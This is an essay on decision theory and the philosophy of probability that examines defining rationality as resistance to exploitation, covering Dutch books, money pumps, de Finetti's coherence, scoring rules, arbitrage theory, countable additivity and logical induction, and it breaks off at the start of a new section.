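# Defining Rationality as Resistance to Exploitation: From de Finetti's Bets to Markets of Bounded Traders

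## What does it mean to define rationality as being impossible to exploit?

In decision theory and the philosophy of probability, several theories define a rational agent as one from which no bettor or trader of some specified kind can reliably take money. An agent here is anything that has beliefs or preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The idea goes back to the 1920s and 1930s, when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti each connected the laws of probability with bets that lose money whatever happens. Later versions apply to choices as well as beliefs, and to reasoners with limited computing power.

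### Tickets on rain

Suppose someone will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. (The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets a version of this case as an exercise.) A seller who sells them both tickets collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so the seller pays out $1 and keeps $0.20 whatever the weather.

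People usually interpret the two prices as measures of two beliefs. A *credence* is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. For someone with credence x in rain, the average payoff of the rain ticket is x × $1 + (1 − x) × $0, or $x. If they care only about money, they will pay up to $x for it, so the highest price they will pay measures their credence. An agent's *betting quotient* for a statement is the price at which the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the statement is true. The buyer above has a betting quotient of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. The two tickets form a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens.

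Lowering the prices does not remove the problem. If the agent prices each ticket at $0.40, a trader buys both from the agent for $0.80 and collects $1. More generally, suppose the agent will buy or sell the rain ticket at price p and the other ticket at price q. An agent that buys both tickets loses p + q − 1, and an agent that sells both loses 1 − (p + q). One of these losses is positive unless p and q add up to 1. If they do, and both lie between 0 and 1, no combination of tickets guarantees the agent a loss. Suppose the agent holds a rain tickets and b no-rain tickets, with negative numbers for tickets sold. The agent's net gain is (a − b)(1 − p) if it rains and −(a − b)p if it stays dry, and these two amounts cannot both be negative. A trader may still profit, but only by taking a risk.

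The counterpart of the Dutch book for preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a newly hired academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, and prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the academic prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can return the academic to the original offer $60 poorer after three swaps, and then start again.

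### A theorem, a conclusion and a definition

Three different things go by the name of "the Dutch book argument", and much of the dispute over it comes from running them together.

One is the theorem that if an agent's betting quotients violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees the agent a loss. The sum above proves this for two tickets, and de Finetti's theorem covers any number of statements. The theorem is not about what anyone should think.

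Concluding that people ought not to have betting quotients that break the laws of probability takes more than the Dutch book theorem. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the other premises. The argument assumes that your credences match your betting prices. The theorem then supplies the Dutch book, and a further premise makes you susceptible to losing money to a bookmaker who offers it. Only the last premise, that anyone so susceptible is irrational, is normative, and it is easy to doubt. The agent may know that no such bookmaker lives nearby. It can also refuse to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds the case of a stranger who rewards people whose credences break the laws of probability. Nobody would conclude from this stranger's existence that people ought to break them, so it is unclear why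 the possibility of a swindler should count for more. The money pump argument has the same structure. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates the claim that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited from the claim that such an agent is irrational, and notes that critics have disputed both.

The third thing is a definition, on which an agent is rational if and only if nobody can beat it in this way. De Finetti did something similar when he called degrees of belief *coherent* if no one can make a Dutch book against them. Someone who merely stipulates this definition does not need Hájek's last premise, because "irrational" now just means "beatable". But then calling the buyer of the two rain tickets irrational only reports that a certain pair of tickets exists. A buyer who doesn't care about that has not misunderstood the word, and anyone who wants to use it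 as a criticism needs a separate argument.

### Four settings

An *inexploitability criterion* defines an agent as rational if no opponent in a specified class can beat it in a specified way. Applying the criterion requires specifying four things. The *exploiter class* is the set of bettors or traders the agent must withstand. The *acceptance rule* determines which trades the agent must take. The *winning condition* determines what counts as beating the agent. The *settlement rule* determines which outcomes are possible, and when and how bets pay out.

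| Setting | Rain tickets | Professor's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter class | Anyone who knows the agent's two prices | Anyone who can offer the contracts and knows no more than the professor |
| Acceptance rule | The agent buys or sells either ticket at its own price, in any combination | The professor pays $20 for any swap to a preferred contract |
| Winning condition | The trader gains in every possible outcome | The professor ends with the original contract and less money |
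| Settlement rule | Exactly one of the two tickets pays $1 | The dean honours whichever contract the professor holds at the end |

The rain case looks so clear-cut that these settings are easy to miss. Each of them can change the verdict, though.

Whether an agent passes the test depends partly on which exploiters are allowed. An agent with prices of $0.60 and $0.40 passes the test in the table. But if we allow a trader who already knows that it will rain, and count any actual profit as a win, the agent fails, because the trader can buy rain tickets at $0.60 and collect $1 on each. Almost every other agent would fail too, since only one already certain of rain could avoid losing. Keeping the stricter winning condition avoids this result. As Hájek observes, a bookmaker who knows the outcomes can take your money in the circumstances that actually obtain, but this knowledge doesn't let them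 expose you to a loss whatever happens. *Money-Pump Arguments* instead rules out exploiters who rely on knowledge that the agent lacks, on the grounds that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. That seems right, but it means that a judgement about rationality helps decide which opponents belong in the test.

The acceptance rule matters because an agent that never trades cannot be exploited, so the definition has to oblige the agent to accept some trades. The rule also has to cover combinations of bets. The usual assumption, which Hájek calls the package principle, is that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the bets taken singly. People often violate it for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus, and who would make either of two $2 bets but not both. If the rule lets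 an agent consider the whole package, the buyer who would pay $0.60 for each ticket can take one, decline the other and escape the sure loss. Similarly, a professor who foresees all three offers will pay for the assistant professorship and refuse the next swap, knowing where it leads, although *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs other sequences of offers that exploit agents with foresight too.

Whether the buyer counts as exploitable depends on the winning condition. Suppose the buyer loses $0.20 a day for ten days, notices, and switches permanently to prices of $0.60 and $0.40. By the test in the table, the buyer was exploitable on each of those ten days. Under a condition that counts only profits that grow without limit, the buyer passes, because the total loss stops at $2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a lenient condition of this kind for reasoners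 who are uncertain about mathematics. It requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits from the reasoner.

The settlement rule is perhaps the least obvious of the four. The rain example depends on exactly one ticket paying. Suppose instead that the official who settles the bets pays out on both tickets in light drizzle. Two tickets bought for $1.20 now return either $1 or $2, so the loss is no longer certain. The buyer is now inexploitable by any combination of bets at the same prices, because each price equals the ticket's average payoff for someone with credence 0.4 in proper rain, 0.4 in a dry day and 0.2 in drizzle.

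*Market Logic I*, an online essay on logical induction, concludes that the theory gives no normative evidence for classical logic or classical probability, because its designers put classical logic in at the start. The essay describes an early draft of the theory in which a trader could exchange one share in a statement and one share in its negation for a dollar. If the two shares cost 50 and 45 cents, a trader can buy the pair for 95 cents and make 5 cents on the exchange, and such trades push the two prices towards a total of $1. A version based on intuitionistic logic, in which a statement and its negation need not exhaust the possibilities, does not require the prices to add up to $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) similarly objects that logical induction takes a formal theory as given and leaves open why anyone should put credence in it.

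### Definitions without an "ought"

A *normative claim* is about what someone ought to do or believe, or has reason to do or believe. A *descriptive claim* is only about how things are. For the study of choice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes descriptive theory, which deals with the choices people tend to make, from normative theory, which deals with the choices they ought to tend to make. A *naturalized definition* uses only descriptive terms, so it can't include "ought", "reason" or "good". The model for such definitions comes from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers have tried to explain knowledge or justified belief in terms of causes, or of how reliably a process leads to true beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Naturalism in Epistemology*).

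An inexploitability criterion appears to qualify, because whether any trader in a given class can make unlimited profits from a given series of prices is a mathematical question. Two people who disagree about every question of value could still agree on the answer.

This definition is useful to people who work on artificial agents. Someone predicting what a program will do needs only reason to think that it will have coherent prices, not that it ought to. One such reason might be that its developers keep fixing the weaknesses that lose it money, though whether they do is an empirical question that the definition can't answer. A designer needs a specification precise enough for someone to prove that a program meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues write that in earlier research on mathematical uncertainty, it was unclear what would count as a solution, so researchers listed properties that a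 good reasoner should intuitively have. Garrabrant and colleagues' own list includes calibration and avoiding extreme confidence without proof. They replaced the list with a single criterion, proved that a computable algorithm satisfies it, and then derived many of the listed properties from it.

The property in the rain example is close to what philosophers call structural rationality, meaning that an agent's attitudes fit together. They usually contrast it with substantive rationality, which means responding to reasons such as evidence. An agent can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a case in which the evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in some statement, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. A person who combines 0.61 with 0.40 has two credences that the evidence permits individually but that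 do not fit together, and someone who sold them both tickets at those prices would make one cent. Conversely, someone who is 99% sure of rain under a cloudless sky, with every forecast against it, is safe from Dutch books if they price the ticket on rain at $0.99 and the ticket against it at $0.01. Philosophers still disagree about whether there is any reason to be structurally rational as such, but a naturalized definition lets a designer build a coherent agent without settling that question.

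Jaegwon Kim objected to a similar move when the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 to bring the theory of knowledge within natural science. Kim argued that the result would be pure description and, according to *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized*, that Quine wanted to give up normativity itself. An inexploitability criterion raises a slightly different suspicion, because its users generally keep the word "rational" and much of its normative tone. In *Logical Induction*, a short reference entry on the theory of the same name, Demski and Pace explain that the theory defines rationality through an analogy with prediction markets, and they call beliefs that are computationally hard to win bets against "high-quality". Garrabrant and colleagues interpret their criterion as describing the beliefs that a rational reasoner with limited powers of deduction "should" have. In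 *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) call their criterion for agents that learn to make decisions "normative", although its formal statement mentions only estimates, rewards and tests of hypotheses.

These words can be read as commentary, in which case deleting them removes the norm and leaves the theorems intact. Or the norm may already be built into the theorems, because someone had to choose the exploiter class, the acceptance rule, the winning condition and the settlement rule, and chose them with some idea of good reasoning in mind. The exclusion of better-informed traders looks like such a choice, and perhaps so does the decision to excuse the buyer who lost only $2. Which reading is right depends on whether anyone can justify a particular choice of these four settings without appealing to what a good reasoner ought to withstand.

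## What did de Finetti define, and did he mean it to be free of norms?

Ramsey wrote about sure losses before de Finetti did. His 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* treats the laws of probability as laws of consistency for partial beliefs. In a passage that Berkovitz quotes in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Ramsey argued that if someone broke these laws, their choices would depend on how the same options were presented, which would be absurd. A cunning bettor could then make a book against this person, who would lose whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a passing mention and notes that philosophers still disagree about what Ramsey meant to show by it. He seems to treat the loss as a symptom of the person valuing one option in two ways, which would be just as absurd if no cunning bettor existed.

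De Finetti arrived at the idea independently of Ramsey. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory* (2000), de Finetti had written a complete exposition by April 1928, published before Ramsey did, and seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. Ramsey's essay came out in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti made the sure loss the foundation of the theory.

### The betting game

De Finetti's 1931 paper on the subjective meaning of probability considers an obvious objection to measuring belief with bets, which is that the terms people accept may depend more on their love or fear of risk than on their confidence in the event. De Finetti conceded this for a single bet, so he imagined someone who has to keep a betting bank on a list of events and accept any bet, in either direction, at the posted terms. If those terms violate the theorems of probability, the banker will lose for certain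 to a competitor who knows how to exploit the mistake. De Finetti called people who avoid this mistake coherent. Maggis (2023) translates the passage in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*.

Gillies, who mostly follows de Finetti's lectures of 1937, presents the game as an experiment. A psychologist, Ms A, wants to measure how strongly Mr B believes that some event will happen. Mr B names a betting quotient q. Ms A then chooses the stake S, which can be positive or negative but must be small compared with Mr B's wealth. Mr B pays her qS and receives S if the event happens, so he gains S(1 − q) if it does and loses qS if it doesn't. If the stake is negative, he sells the bet instead of buying it. For example, if q is 0.6 and S is −$10, he receives $6 now and pays out $10 if the event happens.

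De Finetti used to have his students post betting quotients on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter knew more about football than anyone else there and nearly always did best. A football match also illustrates the law of additivity, which requires that the probability of one or the other of two incompatible events equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

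Suppose Mr B posts 0.50 for a home win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.70 for "home win or draw". The last number should be 0.80, the sum of the first two. Ms A sells him a $1 ticket on the home win for $0.50 and one on the draw for $0.30, and buys from him a $1 ticket on "home win or draw" for $0.70. He is $0.10 down before the match starts. If the home side wins or the match is a draw, he collects $1 on one of the tickets he bought and pays $1 on the ticket he sold. If the away side wins, none of the tickets pays. He ends up $0.10 down whatever the result.

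Had he posted 0.90 for "home win or draw", Ms A would have reversed every trade. He would have received $0.80 for the two separate tickets and paid $0.90 for the combined one, with the same loss. In general, if the stakes are S on each of the two separate events and −S on the combined one, the payouts cancel and his gain is

S × [q(win or draw) − q(win) − q(draw)].

The result of the match doesn't appear in this expression. Ms A chooses the sign of S, so she can make the gain negative unless the bracket is zero. She also chooses the size of S, and a stake of $1,000 turns the ten cents into $100.

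Breaking either of the other two axioms costs Mr B money on a single ticket. If he posts a negative price, he is offering to pay someone to take a ticket on which he may also have to pay out. If he posts any price other than 1 for an event that is certain to happen, he loses the difference.

This proves that everyone who breaks the laws of probability is exploitable. A definition of coherence also needs the converse, because if some more elaborate set of bets could exploit prices that obey the laws, nobody would be coherent. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. They showed that if prices obey the laws, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

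The reason is that at such prices every ticket has an average gain of zero. Suppose Mr B posts 0.50 for a home win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.20 for an away win. A home-win ticket gains him $0.50 if the home side wins and loses him $0.50 otherwise. His average gain, weighted by his own prices, is 0.50 × $0.50 − 0.30 × $0.50 − 0.20 × $0.50, or zero. The average is also zero for every other ticket he prices in line with the axioms, whether he buys or sells it, and so for any finite collection of them. A collection that lost money in all three outcomes would have a negative average, so no such collection exists. Maggis gives a general proof along these lines and credits both directions to de Finetti's 1931 paper, which argues in prose with little formal mathematics.

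Together, the two theorems let anyone test whether a set of prices is coherent by checking it against the axioms, without searching through every possible combination of bets. But the equivalence depends on how many bets are allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many, and an opponent who can place infinitely many can enforce a further law, countable additivity. The equivalence also requires the axioms and the settlement rule to agree about what is certain. Suppose the axioms require a price of 1 only for the truths of elementary logic. Mr B can then obey all of them and still price at 0.90 the statement that nothing is both red and green all over. If he sells that ticket, he is bound to lose ten cents. The converse theorem can be restored either by requiring him to price such statements at 1 or by no longer counting this as a sure loss,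 and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other.

### Did he define probability or measure it?

De Finetti wanted bets to give the word "probability" a meaning. In the 1937 lectures, which Suppes quotes in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*, he wrote that a notion is only a meaningless word until people know how to verify, in practice, statements that use it. His example was simultaneity, which physicists had thought perfectly clear until Einstein gave a procedure with light signals for checking whether two events are simultaneous. He referred to Percy Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the best-known statement of operationalism. On this view, the operations used to measure a quantity give its concept a meaning. De Finetti later asked for an operational definition of probability in the manner of Mach, Einstein and Bridgman. The experiments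 would examine how a person, real or hypothetical, behaves under uncertainty.

Many philosophers have taken de Finetti to mean that a person's probability for an event just is the price at which they are disposed to bet on it. On that reading, his definition is fully naturalized, because credences are prices and coherence is a property of prices.

De Finetti's *Probabilism*, a 1931 essay published in English in 1989, supports at least the last part of this. In it, he denies that any experience could prove a person's probability for an event right or wrong. He imagines a numerologist who gives a probability of 9/10 to the number 7 coming up in a lottery draw and 8/10 to the number 39. To be consistent, the numerologist must give at least 7/10 to both coming up. (At 6/10, Ms A could sell him tickets on the two numbers for $1.70 and buy his ticket on the pair for $0.60. He would have paid a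 net $1.10 and could get back at most $1.) If the numerologist is consistent, de Finetti thought, his reasoning is as legitimate by the logic of probability as that of someone who treats all the combinations as equally likely. De Finetti agreed that the numerologist is crazy, but he compared this judgment to his horror at someone who thinks castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, which he would call bad taste and saw no sense in calling an error.

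Critics object to this tolerance. Hájek describes the view as a permissive epistemology that allows states of mind people would normally call crazy.

Berkovitz thinks this whole picture is wrong. He argues that by an "operational definition" de Finetti meant one that makes probabilities measurable. In his later two-volume work *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti wrote of using a person's observable decisions to test their opinions, which nobody can observe directly. The opinions would then exist before the bet, just as a battery has a voltage before anyone connects a voltmeter. Berkovitz adds that one operation can't both define a quantity and measure it, because a measurement can be inaccurate, while the result of a defining operation is correct by definition. If a particular rod in Paris defines the metre, for example, it makes no sense to ask whether that rod is a metre long.

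On this interpretation the theory is normative in two ways. People's degrees of expectation should be coherent, and they should come from rigorous inductive reasoning. De Finetti advised anyone evaluating a probability to think about every aspect of the problem, imagine how things might go, and look for the reasons behind other people's evaluations. He warned against supposing that a subjective choice is arbitrary and needs no effort, and against leaving the evaluation to a mechanical procedure. Even in *Probabilism*, he says that people are free to set the probabilities by instinct, as opposed to caprice.

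Berkovitz's claim about measurement is better supported than his claim about the second norm, the demand for rigorous reasoning. De Finetti did advise people to reason rigorously, but he also held, as Berkovitz reports, that coherence is the only universal requirement on a probability evaluation. A careless forecaster and a careful one can post the same coherent prices, and no one could distinguish them by betting against them. Rigorous reasoning is therefore a norm in de Finetti's later writings, but it has no role in the definition of coherence.

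De Finetti's texts also vary more than either reading suggests. Berkovitz concentrates on the later work. In 1937 de Finetti found it trivial and obvious that bets reveal a person's probabilities, and even *Theory of Probability* has a sentence in which the value revealed by a betting or scoring scheme is the person's probability "by definition". People also don't always have an opinion for the bet to measure. Berkovitz notes that many bets would concern events the person has never thought about, and suggests that the invitation to bet would prompt them to work out a probability. That seems plausible, but in those cases the bet helps to create the opinion it is supposed to measure.

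### Two worries about prices

De Finetti's doubts about betting are better evidence of what he meant than his use of the word "definition". One doubt was about the falling value of extra money. Suppose someone with $500 in savings thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not. They might pay $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but refuse to pay more than $300 for one that pays $1,000, because losing $500 would ruin them. Their betting quotient falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the quotient is the credence, they are less confident of rain when the ticket is larger. De Finetti instead treated this effect as a source of distortion, which makes sense only if the credence is separate from the quotient. Berkovitz credits this point to Eriksson and Hájek.

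An operationalist can reply by writing small stakes into the definition. De Finetti thought that, within the limits of everyday affairs, people value money roughly in proportion to its amount. But Ramsey had already noted that people can't be bothered with trifles. Gillies answers that a sensible experimenter can find a stake large enough to make Mr B think but too small to hurt him. The experimenter still needs a reason to prefer that stake to others, and the natural reason is that it makes the price match Mr B's confidence. The same reasoning appears in the 1931 paper, whose opening objection concerns things that interfere with the degree of trust "that we intend to measure". On this point, the early de Finetti agrees with Berkovitz's reading of the later one.

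The other doubt was that the agent might misreport. Gillies gives the example of a share dealer. If a customer says they want to sell 100 shares and asks what they are worth, the dealer will quote a little below the true figure, hoping to buy cheaply. If the customer wants to buy, the dealer will quote above it. The dealer is under pressure to quote honestly only when they don't know whether the customer will buy or sell. This is why Mr B has to name q before Ms A chooses the sign of S.

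The precaution works only while Mr B has no idea what Ms A will do. Suppose his credence in rain is 0.60 and he knows that she will buy rain tickets at any price up to $0.80. If he posts 0.60, he expects to break even. If he posts 0.75, he receives $0.75 for a ticket on which he expects to pay out $0.60, an expected profit of $0.15. He can also post 0.25 for no rain, so that his prices add up to 1 and no Dutch book is possible. His prices are then coherent, but he has misstated his credences, which he could not do if posted prices were credences by definition. In his later work de Finetti worried about this kind of manoeuvring, in which either side takes advantage of differences in information, competence or shrewdness.

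These two worries seem to me­rit more weight than the slogans about operational definitions, and they favour Berkovitz.

### A forecast with no opponent

De Finetti solved this by removing the bookmaker. In 1950 Glenn Brier had proposed a way to score probabilistic weather forecasts. A forecaster states a probability d of rain and receives a penalty of (1 − d)² if it rains and d² if it stays dry. De Finetti adopted a variant in which the penalties for different events can have different weights. The weights are fixed in advance to keep the sums of money in a range where people value them in proportion to their size.

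The same person, with a credence of 0.60 in rain, expects a penalty of 0.60 × (1 − d)² + 0.40 × d² for posting d. The expected penalty is 0.24 if they post 0.60, 0.25 if they post 0.50, and 0.2625 if they post 0.75, which was the profitable lie in the betting game. For any credence p, the expected penalty equals p(1 − p) + (d − p)², which is smallest when d equals p. Other people's plans don't affect this penalty, so a forecaster who wants to minimize it has no reason to post anything other than their credence.

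Berkovitz also argues that if bets had defined probability, de Finetti would have changed the definition when he replaced them with penalties. Berkovitz finds no sign that de Finetti thought he was doing that. De Finetti appears to have regarded the new method as a better tool, useful among other things for psychological experiments.

However, the penalty reveals a person's credences only if they are already coherent. Someone with a credence of 0.60 in rain and 0.60 in no rain will minimise their expected penalty, as they calculate it, by posting 0.50 for each, so their forecasts will look coherent even though their credences are not.

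Coherence needs a new definition because there is no longer an opponent to make a Dutch book. De Finetti called a set of forecasts coherent if no rival set for the same events would incur a smaller penalty in every possible outcome. Suppose someone posts 0.60 for rain and 0.60 for no rain. Rain or dry, the penalty is 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52. A forecaster who posts 0.50 for each incurs a penalty of 0.50 in either case. The first set is worse whatever the weather, so it is incoherent. The theorem carries over in both directions. Every set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability incurs a larger penalty in every outcome than some set that obeys them, and no set that obeys them incurs a larger penalty in every outcome than any other set.

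This change removes most of what "inexploitability" meant. There is no exploiter class, and the acceptance rule now only requires the forecaster to post a number. A sure loss no longer shows incoherence, since a coherent forecaster who posts 0.50 twice also loses 0.50 for certain. The incoherent forecaster is at fault because they could have posted other numbers that would lose less whatever happens. This is close to Ramsey's complaint, since the fault is now found by comparing the agent's own options and doesn't depend on anyone being ready to profit from it.

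The scoring version avoids some familiar objections to the betting version, such as that clever bookmakers are rare or that the agent may refuse to bet with them. But as Berkovitz acknowledges, it still relies on the package principle, because it adds up penalties across events just as the betting version adds up bets.

It also requires choosing a penalty. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, someone with a credence of 0.60 in rain would minimize their expected penalty by posting 1. The person who posted 0.60 twice would also no longer be incoherent, because the total penalties for rain and for dry weather would add up to 2 for every pair of forecasts, so no pair could do better than another in both cases. Whether forecasts count as incoherent therefore depends on the kind of penalty used. One good reason for choosing the square is that it rewards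 people for reporting what they think, but that reason is about what makes a good measurement and comes from outside the mathematics.

### Events that nobody can check

De Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify. This restriction follows from how bets pay out in the betting game. Suppose Mr B sets a price of 0.90 on a ticket that pays if it rained on this spot at noon exactly a million years ago, and the same price on a ticket that pays if it stayed dry. If nobody can ever find out, neither ticket will be settled and he will never lose anything, so any pair of prices passes the test. Berkovitz applies the same restriction to the scoring version by multiplying each penalty by 1 if the event is verifiable and by 0 if it isn't.

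Berkovitz attributes the restriction to de Finetti's view that probabilities are instruments for managing uncertainty. An expectation that nothing could fulfil or disappoint is useless for that purpose. Suppes traces a similar attitude to the Italian pragmatist Giovanni Vailati, whom de Finetti admired. Vailati thought that holding one belief instead of another meant having different expectations about future experience.

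This makes coherence narrower than consistency. Ramsey would presumably call Mr B's two prices for the ancient weather inconsistent whether or not anyone can check what the weather was. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti's notion doesn't apply to them, and Berkovitz concludes that interpreters who equate the two notions have misunderstood de Finetti. The evidence is mixed. *Probabilism* describes the laws of probability as the relations that prevent internal contradiction. The Italian *coerenza* can mean either coherence or consistency, and Henry Kyburg, who translated the 1937 lectures, reported that de Finetti found "consistent" perfectly acceptable. De Finetti may have thought of incoherence as a contradiction that shows up only where bets can be settled.

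De Finetti admitted that the notion of a verifiable event is often vague and comes in degrees, and he left it to be judged case by case. Scientific laws are an important example. Gillies holds that betting can't measure belief in a universal law, since a bet on a law that covers all times and places can be lost but never finally won. Because de Finetti's definition depends on verifiability, it needs a rule for when a bet is settled, and he deliberately left that rule to be filled in according to what is useful.

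### The 1931 paper as a theory of arbitrage

Maggis reads the 1931 paper as the beginning of arbitrage theory, the part of finance that deals with riskless profits from mismatched prices. A central theorem of that field, from the 1970s, is roughly that a market offers no such profits exactly when some probability distribution makes every asset's price equal to its average future payoff. Apart from an adjustment for interest, de Finetti had shown the same thing for a bookmaker's prices some forty years earlier.

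De Finetti's condition is weaker than the usual one in finance. It rules out only sets of bets that lose the bookmaker at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome. Suppose Mr B posts a price of zero for an away win that he admits is possible. Ms A can take any number of free tickets, with no risk of loss and some chance of a large gain. De Finetti's condition allows this price, though the finance condition forbids it, because Mr B loses nothing if the away side fails to win. Maggis gives a more extreme case, a contract priced at zero that always pays more than zero and at most 1. The buyer gains in every outcome, but the price is still coherent because the gain can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed positive amount is guaranteed.

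As a theory of markets, this needs no "ought", because traders take riskless profits where they find them and their trades push prices back into line. De Finetti's own wording in 1931 is more normative. In the Italian text that Maggis prints, a bookmaker who breaks the rules *pecca di coerenza* ("falls short in coherence"), and the verb can also mean "to sin". De Finetti says the bookmaker has made an error, and he describes the calculus of probability as the theory that teaches people to be coherent. His definition doesn't need this normative language, but it defines coherence rather than rationality. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti thought coherence was necessary for a person's expectations to be rational, and his example of the numerologist shows how much he thought it left out.

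## How does the verdict change with the bookmaker's powers?

De Finetti's betting game gives Ms A some powers and withholds others. Once Mr B has named his prices, she may place any finite number of bets, on either side and in any combination. She places them all at one time, and nobody disputes which outcomes are possible. Under those rules Mr B is safe exactly when his prices obey the finite laws of probability. Later writers have altered nearly every one of these powers, and the rule that Mr B has to obey changes with them. (Most of them call Ms A the bookmaker, though Hájek remarks that at a racetrack the bookmaker is the one who posts the odds.)

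People deny the bookmaker a power for two reasons. Sometimes nobody could exercise it, as when a bet would depend on something no one will ever find out. At other times, the power would let her beat people who seem perfectly reasonable. A definition that rests on the second reason can't explain what makes those people reasonable, because its author already assumed they were.

### How many bets may she place?

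De Finetti imagined a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Suppose Mr B thinks every ticket is equally likely to win. If he values a ticket that pays $1 at a tenth of a cent, Ms A can sell him 1,001 of them for $1.001, and he can win back at most $1. However small the price, some finite number of tickets will cost more than the prize. So he has to price every ticket at zero, although he is certain that one of them will win.

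No finite set of bets can now guarantee him a loss. If Ms A takes a million tickets from him for nothing, he pays out $1 when the winning number is among them and otherwise breaks even. But if she can take all the tickets, he owes her $1 whichever number comes up. He loses even if he refuses to sell for nothing, because she can offer $0.25 for the first ticket, $0.125 for the second, and half the previous price for each one after that. Each sale looks like pure profit to him, but he collects only $0.50 in total and must pay out $1.

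He has broken the rule of *countable additivity*. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible events will occur must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Mr B's prices add up to 0 when they should add up to 1. To obey the rule, he would have to price some tickets higher than others, since any countably additive set of prices puts at least 99% of the probability on some finite batch of tickets and leaves at most 1% for the infinitely many others.

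De Finetti didn't want the laws of probability to force that favouritism on anyone. Howson, in *Beyond Finite Additivity*, explains that de Finetti counted prices as coherent whenever no finite set of bets could guarantee a loss for whoever set them, which makes the even-handed lottery coherent by definition. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book founded the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, also left out countable additivity, preferring to treat it as a special hypothesis for particular problems. Savage wanted a probability for every set of possible states. A finitely additive measure can extend length to every set of points on a line, but Savage assumed that no countably additive measure can. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, points out that the probabilities in Savage's own model cannot be countably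 additive.

Savage's reason is mathematical. De Finetti's looks more like a judgement that Mr B's opinion about the lottery is a permissible one.

There is another objection to infinite books, which is that they beat too many people. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses a version that Vann McGee published in 1999. Mr B thinks a coin is fair, and Ms A offers him an endless series of bets on when it will first land tails:

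- The first bet costs him £1 if the first toss is heads and wins him £3 if it is tails.
- The second costs him £4 if the first tails comes on toss one and wins him £12 if it comes on toss two.
- The third costs him £12 if the first tails comes on toss two and wins him £32 if it comes on toss three.

The series continues in the same way. By his own credences, he gains £1 on average from each bet. On the second, for example, −£4 × 1/2 + £12 × 1/4 = £1. But if the first toss is tails, he wins £3 on the first bet and loses £4 on the second. If tails first comes later, he loses £1 on the first bet, then wins one later bet and loses the same amount on the next. If tails never comes, he still loses £1 on the first bet. He loses £1 overall in every case, even though his credences are countably additive.

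Lopez-Wild says the trick works because the stakes grow. After n bets Mr B's expected gain is £n, but the whole series is worth −£1, so the value of the whole can't be inferred from the value of its parts. The statistician David Freedman had allowed infinitely many bets only if the running total stays within some fixed limit at every stage and in every outcome. With that limit, Ms A can beat Mr B if and only if he violates countable additivity.

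Lopez-Wild defends a restriction like this partly on the grounds that no real gambler has unlimited money. But no real gambler can buy infinitely many lottery tickets either, so an appeal to realism leads back to de Finetti's finite bets. A better defence is that a loss can be a sign of irrationality only if the agent could have avoided it. Hájek makes a similar point with a joke about a rule whose breakers all eventually die. That is no reason to follow the rule, because its followers die too. The avoidability defence is a good descriptive reason to disqualify an uncapped Ms A, since almost everyone fails against her. It doesn't help to choose between finite bets and capped infinite ones, because some agents pass each of those tests and others fail.

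Ms A would be stronger still if she could trade on uncountably many tickets at once. Suppose Mr B thinks a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a line one inch long. He prices a ticket on any single point at zero, so if Ms A takes one on every point, he will owe her $1 wherever the dart lands. Statisticians use this distribution all the time, and nobody thinks they should stop. One way to protect them is to let Mr B refuse any trade he doesn't expect to profit from. Ms A then has to pay something for each ticket, and uncountably many positive payments can't add up to a finite sum. The same rule doesn't protect him in de Finetti's lottery, where her payments came to only $0.50. So under this rule Ms A can force him to obey countable additivity but nothing stronger. Bartha, in *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery*, recommends a more relaxed policy of giving up countable additivity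 for that lottery and keeping it in most applications.

### May Mr B quote two prices?

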